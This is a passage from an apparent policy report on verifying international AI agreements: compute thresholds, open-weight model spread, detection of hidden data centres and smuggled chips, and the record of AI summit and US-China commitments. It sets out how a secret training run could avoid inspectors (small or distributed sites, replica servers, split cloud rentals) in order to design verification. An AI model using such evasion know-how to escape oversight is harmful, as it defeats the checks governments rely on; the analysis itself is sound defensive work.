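After three years at the sixfold rate, the EU would have to lower its threshold to 4.6 × 10²² FLOP to cover the same ability. The European Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose from roughly 10²³ FLOP, so the lower threshold would bring in models that the Act's rules on general-purpose AI mostly don't cover now. Inspectors would also have to look for groups of 45 chips instead of 9,600. Many universities and ordinary companies have that many, and few of them are doing anything that an AI agreement would need to restrict.

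California's higher threshold becomes outdated just as fast. The training compute needed for a model that takes slightly more than 10²⁶ FLOP today would fall below that threshold almost immediately, and below the EU's in about 15 months.

Epoch AI's rate comes from a statistical analysis of leading models that separates the effect of more compute from that of better software. It describes past progress, and future progress could be faster if AI takes over more AI research. A threefold rate would give regulators more time, but the compute needed for the ability in the table would still fall below MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in just over two years.

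The erosion matters much less if a rule is meant to catch new abilities. Leading developers have generally used more compute for each generation of models, so their largest training runs can stay above a fixed threshold even as older abilities come to require less compute. The EU can also change its threshold, and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk because of its abilities. But testing abilities is harder than counting operations, and someone has to know that a model exists before they can test it.

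### What a few months are worth

Supporters of agreements accept that most AI abilities eventually spread, but argue that the most dangerous ones appear first in a few companies, that using AI on a large scale still requires many chips, and that delaying the spread gives everyone else time to prepare.

The first part of this reply fits what happened with hacking in 2026. While Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, the selected organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) prematurely argued in June that freely available models had already made such restrictions pointless. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, the leading open model for hacking at the time, and found it still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.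 GLM-5.3 came out in August, so the restriction gave defenders about four or five months.

Those months help only if defenders get repairs to users in time. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could use published repairs to Firefox to work out attacks on people who had not yet received them. It succeeded against six recent versions, for about $1,000 each. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described October's wave of critical vulnerability disclosures as the moment when AI's risks to cybersecurity began to materialise. Lambert also thought the strain on emergency responders looked like a sign that the system was working. Software companies can at least distribute repairs within days or weeks. A five-month delay would help much less against a model that helped people make biological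 weapons, because new vaccines and stockpiles usually take longer.

Chips remain far more concentrated than weights. About 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A state that wanted to automate its research with hundreds of thousands of AI agents would still need large data centres. Other states could look for and inspect these, though it might hide them or obtain chips secretly. But a criminal group can do serious damage with a few thousand dollars of rented computing. Chip controls therefore limit what governments and large companies can do with an open model much more than they limit what a small group can do.

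A few months is also very short for diplomacy. Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than ten years. They could not negotiate separately over every new model, so they would have to agree on tests and responses in advance.

### Which rules survive

A ban on possessing GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro would be nearly impossible to enforce, because nobody knows who has copies. Requirements to check users' identities, keep logs, watermark text or refuse dangerous requests would still bind companies that host these models, but not a person running a private copy.

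The spread of capable AI weakens rules on conduct less, since breaking into a hospital's network is a crime whichever model the attacker used. The police still have to find the attacker, and if the attacker used an open model, there may be no company they can ask for records. Rules on very large data centres also keep working for as long as the activity they restrict needs that many chips. The table suggests that training a model of a fixed ability may need that many for only a few years. Running huge numbers of AI agents could need them for much longer.

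Governments could also regulate the publication of weights, which is among the easiest acts in AI to detect because the developer announces it. But punishment comes too late. In the repeated game described earlier, a cheat's extra gains end soon after discovery, whereas a published model stays available however severely its developer is punished. A useful rule would therefore have to apply before publication. It could, for example, require an independent test of each model's hacking and biological skills, and require developers to withhold the weights of any model that failed. Z.ai's two-week delay shows that at least one leading developer will accept something similar voluntarily, although the weights still came out.

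A rule requiring companies to withhold dangerous models would have to cover both China and the United States. Otherwise, people could still turn to a model from the country left out, such as China's Kimi K3.1 Pro or Amazon's Ergo in the United States. There are few developers to supervise for now. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes the use of such models as heavily concentrated, despite the large number of releases.

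Even a rule that everyone obeyed would mainly delay the spread of capable AI. It would not cover stolen weights, or models that a government kept for its own use. If the compute needed for training keeps falling at Epoch AI's rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take less than 5 × 10²³ in three years. Many more organisations could then build an equally capable one and decide for themselves whether to publish it.

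## Could secret data centres or diverted chips stay hidden?

Rules on very large data centres can still work after open-weight models spread, but only if nobody can run such a data centre in secret. The meters and network taps described earlier are useless in a building that inspectors don't know about. Analysts can search for the building, or track the chips and notice when some go missing. American controls on chip exports to China are the best evidence of how well tracking works.

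### How large a secret project would be

Suppose a developer secretly attempts a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the size at which California's law applies, and wants to finish in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, the developer needs

10²⁶ ÷ [(4 × 10¹⁴) × (7.8 × 10⁶)] ≈ 32,000 chips.

At 1.4 kilowatts each, these chips draw about 45 megawatts (MW), as much as 37,000 American homes. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, had 946 MW of power for its computers, about 21 times as much. The secret site would be small for the AI industry but larger than most factories. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, counts only about fifty industrial sites in the United States that use 150 MW or more. At sites that size, a 30 MW data centre would account for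 no more than a fifth of the load. These sites are refineries, steel mills, chip factories and similar plants, whose output and energy use already appear in many public records.

A patient developer could use a much smaller site.

| Length of the run | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 1 year | 7,900 | 11 MW |
| 2 years | 4,000 | 6 MW |

Developers seldom train for so long, because a rival who starts later with better chips and methods will overtake them. In a simple model from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), the length in years of the longest run worth starting is 1 divided by the sum of the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At recent rates that is 1 ÷ (0.31 + 1.10 + 1.25), or about four and a half months. Rahman estimates that a treaty that slowed all three would extend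 this to about two years. A successful agreement would therefore make slow, small, secret runs more worthwhile.

### Satellites and electricity meters

According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), analysts can reliably find a data centre in satellite images if it uses more than about 10 MW, enough for 10,000 H100 chips, and its owner hasn't tried to hide it. The main clue is the cooling equipment. A 10 MW data centre fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs large chillers or rows of cooling towers, and only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. At 1 MW, the chillers look like those on a hospital or hotel, and a hundred H100s fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

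The 10 MW figure is based on a single test, in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better than the classifier, but owners can disguise a site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can fully rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The 32,000 chips in the example fall within that range.

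Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) describes infrared images as a particularly promising way to find concealed data centres. But many factories are hot too. The IAEA uses satellite images to check what governments tell it and to decide where to send inspectors, and that is probably the best way to use them for AI as well. Baker and colleagues also treat them as a supplement to other evidence. Public researchers at Epoch AI already map large sites from satellite images and building permits in *AI data centers*, and their reports cover Huawei's Horinger data centre in China. They had located about 15% of the world's leading AI chips when Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, though they were looking only for the largest sites.

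Electricity data can reveal much smaller sites if the utility cooperates. Parshall studied how to find groups of 16 H100s, about the most that MIRI's draft treaty would allow outside a monitored facility. With cooling, such a group draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 homes. Most businesses use far less power when they are closed. Among 796 measured buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six typically had an average load above 90% of their peak.

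Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, at about 4,000 sites by Parshall's estimate. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power it sent down each line with the total on customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

This works less well if the chips share a meter with a large factory, and not at all if they run on their own generator. It also depends on utilities reporting honestly. A government can trust its own utilities when it is looking for a private company's secret project, but if it runs the project itself, it can decide what they tell foreign inspectors.

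### Training over many sites

A developer might also train without a large site. With the newer training methods mentioned earlier, groups of chips combine their results only occasionally, so they can be far apart and use ordinary internet connections.

The largest known run of this kind, described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin and colleagues, 2026), let anyone contribute chips and trained a model with 72 billion parameters. Rahman estimates that the training took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 200 times less than in the example. A more recent but smaller run, described in *Agora* (2026), used 330 contributors' machines, most of them with consumer graphics chips. In 40 days they trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters, which learned almost as well as a comparison model trained in one place.

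Rahman simulated what a determined developer could do with sites no larger than MIRI's limit of 16 H100s. The chips and other equipment would cost about $1.6 million for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, $31 million for 10²⁵ and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶. The cost rises steeply because many small sites duplicate some of each other's work, and none has enough memory for a very large model. The 10²⁶ FLOP run would produce a model only about as good as one trained in a single data centre with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

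These costs are uncertain because the simulation is based on experiments with at most 16 sites, while Rahman's run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need 4,706. Parshall changed parts of the simulation, assumed faster internet connections and estimated that the run would need 298 sites. At Rahman's prices, the equipment for 298 sites would cost about $240 million, which many companies and almost any government could afford.

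Open projects of this kind are still far behind the leading developers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that their largest training runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest conventional ones. The compute they used was growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for the leaders, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. The paper considers this unlikely because volunteers probably won't contribute enough chips. That limit applies less to a government or rich company, which could buy its own.

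*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Mueller's more sceptical view that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so controlling it would mean controlling computing in general. If methods for training over the internet keep improving, large training runs might become physically undetectable within a decade. A secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP over the internet would be about 200 times larger than any published so far.

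### The odds of finding a hidden network

Each small site is harder to notice than a large one, but inspectors have more of them to find. Suppose inspectors visit n of N possible hiding places, chosen at random, and m of the N contain hidden chips. The chance of finding at least one is about

1 − (1 − n/N)ᵐ.

Parshall estimates that 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to conceal a group of 16 chips. If a run needs 131 such groups, inspectors who visit 5,300 sites over two years have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The table shows how many visits a year inspectors need to have the same chance with runs of different sizes. The last column shows Parshall's worst case for inspectors, in which small groups can hide in sites much larger than they need.

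| Size of secret run | Groups of 16 chips | Inspections a year | Inspections a year, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,000 | 40,000 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,600 | 6,700 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 270 | 800 |

The American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so most of these numbers are feasible. Larger runs are easier to find because they need more sites. If Rahman's estimate of 4,706 sites is closer to the truth for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about 75 inspections a year would be enough.

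The estimate assumes that inspectors always recognise hidden chips when they visit. If they missed half of the hidden chips, they would need twice as many visits. It also assumes that the chips use power from the public grid, that the grid data have not been falsified, and that a hidden group uses no more than a fifth of its host's electricity. Finding one group counts as success, even if inspectors find it near the end of the two years and it doesn't lead them to any others. The 95% therefore applies to a private project in a country whose government wants to find it. For a site that a state actively conceals, Koopmanschap and Barten give no probability and say the uncertainty is large.

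A secret project also has to keep its staff quiet. Parshall calculates that maintaining about 130 groups of chips would take at least one or two full-time technicians, and electricians, internet providers and building staff might notice something odd. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that intelligence agencies start with the people and organisations most likely to do forbidden research. They could search financial records for unusual hiring and chip rentals, or run sting operations against researchers willing to join a secret project. The paper also recommends anonymous channels for whistleblowers.

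The defector who exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme came forward only after many years. A training run takes much less time, so an agreement would need people to come forward much sooner. A small project also has fewer people who might come forward.

### Chips that went missing

Investigators can use sales records to trace chips without first finding the data centres, because the manufacturer has a record of each chip before anyone can hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could match 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million were in China and 3.4 million had other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

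The 32,000 chips in the example are 0.16% of the total. To rule out a secret run of that size from sales records alone, investigators would have to account for more than 99.8% of all chips. The missing million probably belong to many different owners, most with nothing to hide, but investigators cannot prove that from the records.

US export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, show what happens when people try to defeat this kind of tracking. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of these chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. Part of its evidence was 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considered this figure unreliable.

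Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China and about twenty times what the example requires. Indictments and press investigations provide evidence for the equivalent of nearly 300,000 smuggled H100s.

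Trade statistics provide separate evidence that anyone can check without entering the countries involved. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though such figures can also disagree for reasons other than smuggling.

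American prosecutors have traced some of the shipments. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million of NVIDIA chips. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases since 2025 with the same pattern of shell companies and false paperwork.

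In a case they expanded on 8 December 2026, prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Super Micro and a Chinese electronics executive working on behalf of Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, diverted NVIDIA chips to China (PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026)). The group allegedly showed American inspectors replica servers after the real ones had left for China (The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026)). If this is true, inspectors who only count servers can miss a violation, so they have to verify that each machine contains the chips its maker sold.

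If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, investigators and journalists have found evidence of a little under half of the smuggled chips. That is a lot for a system that did not track individual chips. But most of the discoveries came after the chips had reached China, and investigators can know that a shipment arrived there without knowing which building it is in.

Smuggling chips could be harder or easier under a treaty than it has been under the export controls. China never agreed to those controls and had no duty to help enforce them. Under a treaty it would have to open its records, and chipmakers could register every new chip. But a government that decided to cheat could give smugglers much more help than they have had so far.

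### Chips that report their location

A register of chips would be easier to maintain if the chips reported their locations by exchanging signals with servers, as described earlier. Scher and Thiergart note that this method needs no access to the building and may reveal only a general location, so it exposes fewer secrets than an inspection. A replica server would also fail this location check unless an attacker had extracted the secret key of the chip it imitated.

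Rahman considers a chip register especially effective against training spread over many sites, because such training needs more chips than training in a single data centre. Rahman also recommends limiting both the memory and the computing power of unregistered equipment, and considers monitoring internet traffic ineffective. Older chips would still be a problem, since most have no secure way to report their location. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins.

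The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a way to verify their location. On 3 December 2026, Congress was considering stricter chip controls as part of its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

### Renting chips abroad

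A company that can rent chips doesn't need to smuggle them. Export controls have traditionally depended on which country a chip is in, so Chinese developers could legally train models on NVIDIA chips in data centres abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that customers could rent about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025. The 32,000 chips in the example would be about one in 280 of the rentable chips.

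Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said the developer Moonshot expected the time between its major models to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to such data centres.

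Rented chips are easier to police than smuggled ones in one respect, because the data centre's owner knows where they are and who pays for them. But the payer may be a front for someone else. A customer can also split a training run between several providers so that none sees enough to report, as money launderers split large deposits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this "compute structuring". It is too early to tell whether providers will detect either practice under the American rule, which does not bind providers that use Chinese chips.

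### How much hidden computing would matter

How much hidden computing an agreement can tolerate depends on what everyone else is allowed to do. If other developers may still train large models as long as they test them, a secret site with 32,000 chips gives its owner little advantage over a site like Colossus 2. If everyone else has stopped, the same site could produce the most capable model in the world. A strict limit would leave even less room for error, since about 320 chips could exceed MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days.

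The amount of hidden compute that can be tolerated will also shrink over time. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a model that needs 32,000 chips today will need about 5,300 a year later. Those chips would use about 7.5 MW, and analysts can't reliably find data centres that small in satellite images. At the threefold rate underlying MIRI's draft, the same drop would take about a year and a half.

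An audit could establish how many chips are missing. Chipmakers would list every chip they had sold, and auditors would ask to see a random sample and confirm that those chips were genuine. By the rule given earlier for random checks, if auditors found all 1,900 chips in a sample, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 32,000 of the world's 20.2 million chips were missing. If Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling is right, a sample of that size today would include about 60 smuggled chips.

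Governments could also test how well they can find hidden data centres. One team would set up real clusters of different sizes in ordinary buildings, and another would search for them using satellite images, electricity data and tips. The most useful results would be how long each search took and the cluster size below which searches usually failed. Governments would learn little about cheating by states unless the United States and China let each other search.

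## What became of governments' commitments

Nearly all the promises governments have made about AI since 2023 are political commitments that nobody checks. These promises are much milder than agreeing to let a rival search for their data centres, which no government has yet done. They can weaken in three ways: fewer governments sign the next text, governments promise less in the next text, or a government acts against what it signed. Only the last of these breaks a promise, and it will be the hardest for outsiders to see.

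AI declarations have often drawn more signatories when they committed governments to less. The general AI summits gained signatories as their declarations became less demanding. The summits on military AI produced a more concrete text in 2026, but some earlier signatories, including the United States, did not sign it. American and Chinese presidents have also begun making promises to each other about AI.

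### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", by intent or by accident. They promised to study the risks together, to cooperate on policies where appropriate, and to meet again. The declaration did not limit what anyone could build.

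Governments kept most of these promises. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired an international scientific report on AI safety, which appeared in interim form in May 2024 and in full in January 2025. A second edition followed in February 2026. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test advanced models. These promises were easy to keep because few governments had a reason to avoid research.

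Governments made the most demanding promise of the summit series in Seoul in May 2024, when ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out shared thresholds for severe risk. These thresholds would mark the point at which a model's abilities would be too dangerous without safeguards. The ministers' examples of such abilities included helping someone make chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight. China took part in the summit but did not sign the ministers' statement. Separately, 16 AI companies published their own commitments.

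The Seoul summit led to a network of government testing institutes, which first met in San Francisco that November. Governments were supposed to have the thresholds ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but they agreed none there. This is the clearest case of governments breaking a summit promise, and it drew almost no comment because no one was responsible for following up on it.

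At the Paris summit, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that dealt mainly with access, openness, jobs and energy. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice President Vance warned in his speech against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. A fall in the number of signatures can therefore reflect either fear of too many rules or a wish for a stronger text.

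The United States and Britain returned a year later in New Delhi, where they and China were among about 90 countries and international organisations that endorsed a declaration. Trustworthy AI was now one of several themes, along with skills, economic growth and energy efficiency, and the declaration was entirely voluntary. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI. The United States could still endorse the declaration because it contained no proposal for such governance.

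Changes in wording don't reliably show what governments do. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States dropped "safety" from its own institute's name that June. Both institutes still test advanced models, and their 2026 results on Chinese open-weight models were more useful to other governments than anything in the Paris or New Delhi declarations.

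### The summits on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, more than 50 countries endorsed a short "Call to Action". At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, more than 60 endorsed a fuller "Blueprint for Action". The third, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, produced a document called "Pathways to Action".

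*The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, records how the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, stopped endorsing the summit's texts. Both endorsed the 2023 text, only the United States endorsed the 2024 text, and neither endorsed the 2026 text. The table lists these texts alongside those of the general summits.

| Text | Signatories | United States | China |
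|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes |
| Military AI: The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 countries | Yes | Yes |
| Military AI: Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 countries | Yes | No |
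| Military AI: A Coruña, February 2026 | 45 countries | No | No |

The number of countries that signed the A Coruña declaration rose after the summit. Only 35 of the 85 countries that attended signed at first, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report. RSIS counted 40 later that month, and the official list in Spain's Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names. They include Britain, France and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons, and Ukraine and Turkey, which are major makers of military drones. The total is still at least 15 lower than in 2024.

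The governments that signed accepted 20 principles. They affirmed that humans are responsible for AI-powered weapons, and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments, operator training and robust testing. They also encouraged sharing information about how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security". Each government decides when that condition applies, so no one can show that a government has withheld too much.

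Delegates gave Reuters several reasons for the low turnout. Some governments hesitated to sign joint agreements while relations between the United States and Europe were tense. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said some were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear limiting themselves more than their adversaries do. RSIS adds that the summit took place months later than planned and that some of the momentum had gone.

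Afina's explanation is the most important for judging the decline. If governments left because the commitments became more demanding, the smaller group may be making a more serious promise than the larger one did. But the text also lost some substance. A commission set up to advise the summits made five main recommendations in September 2025, and RSIS found only two of them in the final document. The missing three were a legally binding agreement to keep nuclear launch decisions in human hands, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a network of experts to help governments that lack expertise. The 2024 text had included a non-binding sentence on human control over nuclear weapons, but the 2026 text omitted the subject.

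### The American declaration and the votes at the UN

The nuclear sentence had been removed once before, from the United States' Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The draft published in February 2023 promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons, but the United States removed that promise from the final version it launched that November. The remaining measures were ones each army could carry out by itself, such as legal reviews, supervision by senior officials, testing, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly.

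By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not. The declaration gained supporters by dropping the nuclear promise, though the United States, Britain and France had already made that promise themselves in 2022.

The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025. The 2025 resolution called for a three-day exchange of views in Geneva in June 2026. RSIS sees the resolutions as a way to take the summits' ideas to more states, and rejects the suggestion that they drew support away from the A Coruña summit.

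A different resolution in 2025 addressed the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. Every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained. RSIS explains that these states do not want others to set conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. This objection is compatible with keeping humans in control of launches, which the United States and China had both endorsed a year earlier in a bilateral statement.

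### What Washington and Beijing have promised each other

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and each side published its own account without announcing any agreement. Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and said that both countries should develop military AI prudently. Both governments included both statements in their published accounts of the meeting, but the presidents did not define human control or provide any way to check it.

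Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold talks on AI safety. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in meetings just before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed for a channel for reporting AI incidents. When Xi visited, both governments announced the channel and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

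The two announcements differ slightly. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), an official Chinese account, refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", to AI incidents, and to a next exchange "in November 2026". According to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", promised a channel for "SI incidents", and said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026". The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese account doesn't mention this agreement and uses "AI" throughout.

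Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. Most researchers use it for systems much smarter than people, which nobody has yet announced. An official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident could therefore claim that an ordinary model had caused it and that the channel was only for superintelligence.

Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The 1963 agreement that created the hotline between Washington and Moscow specified the cables, the radio link and the equipment at each end. A channel also depends on both sides being willing to use it, as the leaders in 1963 already were. In February 2023, after an American jet had shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.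 In September 2026 the American and Chinese armed forces agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

A reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry on 28 September whether China was changing its position, according to *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. China had long supported broad multilateral rules and had recently founded an international organisation for AI cooperation, but the new arrangement looked more like the limited, safety-only approach that the United States preferred. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI. In Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), he also described talks with the United States as an important way to make AI benefit people widely. China therefore presents the deal with Washington as an addition to global rules, which the United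 States opposes.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI, but his descriptions of it varied. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as first saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

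The Chinese account is more general. Xi said that the two countries should work together to guard against the security risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Neither that version nor the Chinese original by Yang and Wang (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, which China's internet regulator published, mentions military use. The Chinese military's news site carried the same Chinese report and added nothing about weapons. Only the phrase "super intelligence" suggests the American vocabulary. Trump is said to have proposed closer cooperation on it, as well as on farm products and energy.

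Xi's sentence is compatible with what Bessent described, and governments often leave things out of such accounts. But it does not commit China to anything specific about weapons. In a dispute, the United States could cite a television interview with its own treasury secretary, and China could reply that it had agreed only to a principle.

Trump's own descriptions were different again. He told NBC that the two leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Back in Washington, he said that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, according to Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026). But in Shenzhen he had opposed global regulation that might hold the technology back, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global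 AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. These positions are consistent if he wants only the two powers to write the rules, but he has not said so.

Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week later, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. The Chinese account of the meeting also does not mention a session of the new AI dialogue, although both governments had promised an exchange around that time. Yonhap had interpreted the American deadline as referring to the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen. If that is right, the presidents' conversation satisfied the deadline, and the officials who would have to work out the details may not have met.

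### What would break each promise

A commitment is easier to enforce if everyone can agree on what would violate it. The next table applies that test to the main commitments.

| Promise | What would break it | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi: cooperate on AI | Little short of refusing all cooperation | Everyone |
| Seoul, May 2024: agree on thresholds for severe risk | Failing to agree on any | Everyone |
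| A Coruña: human responsibility, testing and training | Using an AI weapon that nobody had tested or for which nobody answered | The army that used it |
| Political Declaration: legal review and a way to switch systems off | Fielding a weapon without them | The army that fielded it |
| Lima: human control over nuclear use | Letting a machine decide to launch | The state that built it |
| Washington: a channel for AI incidents | Never setting it up, or perhaps staying silent after a serious incident | The two governments |
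| Shenzhen: humans involved in major military action | Letting AI start such an action alone | The attacker |

As the last column shows, the promises that anyone can check are mostly those that require the least of governments. The exception is the promise to set thresholds, which governments failed to keep. Checking the promises that would restrain an army depends on the army's own information. The published terms of the understandings between the United States and China do not give either side the right to inspect the other, demand records or ask a third party to judge.

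The nuclear promise made in Lima is also narrower than it seems, because it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the warnings that inform it. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a false alarm and told his superiors so. If an AI model had done his job and passed on the warning as genuine, a leader with a few minutes to respond would still have decided whether to launch, so the promise would have been kept. The wording that the United States, Britain and France adopted in 2022 also covers "all actions critical to informing and executing" that decision, which should include judging whether a warning is real.

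A state is unlikely to break the Lima promise for gain, because few leaders want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without them, and the United States had already adopted human control as its policy. The promise is therefore shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, but it may still be useful. A state might automate its launch system because it fears that a rival has done so, and the promise gives it a reason, though not proof, to believe that the rival has not.

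The Shenzhen understanding would restrict more, or almost nothing, depending on which of Bessent's sentences is correct. If a general orders an attack and sends 500 drones that each pick their own targets, the attack complies with the version about major operations, because a human launched it. But it breaks the version about "any military decisions", because the drones decide whom to kill. Governments in the UN talks on autonomous weapons are divided over the same difference, and the inspector in the earlier drone example could not have settled it by looking at the drones.

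The word "major" is also unclear. Neither government has said how many weapons, what type of target or what level of damage would require a person to be involved. If a single drone sank a patrol boat by mistake, the strike might not count as major when the drone fired, but could become major if the other side retaliated.

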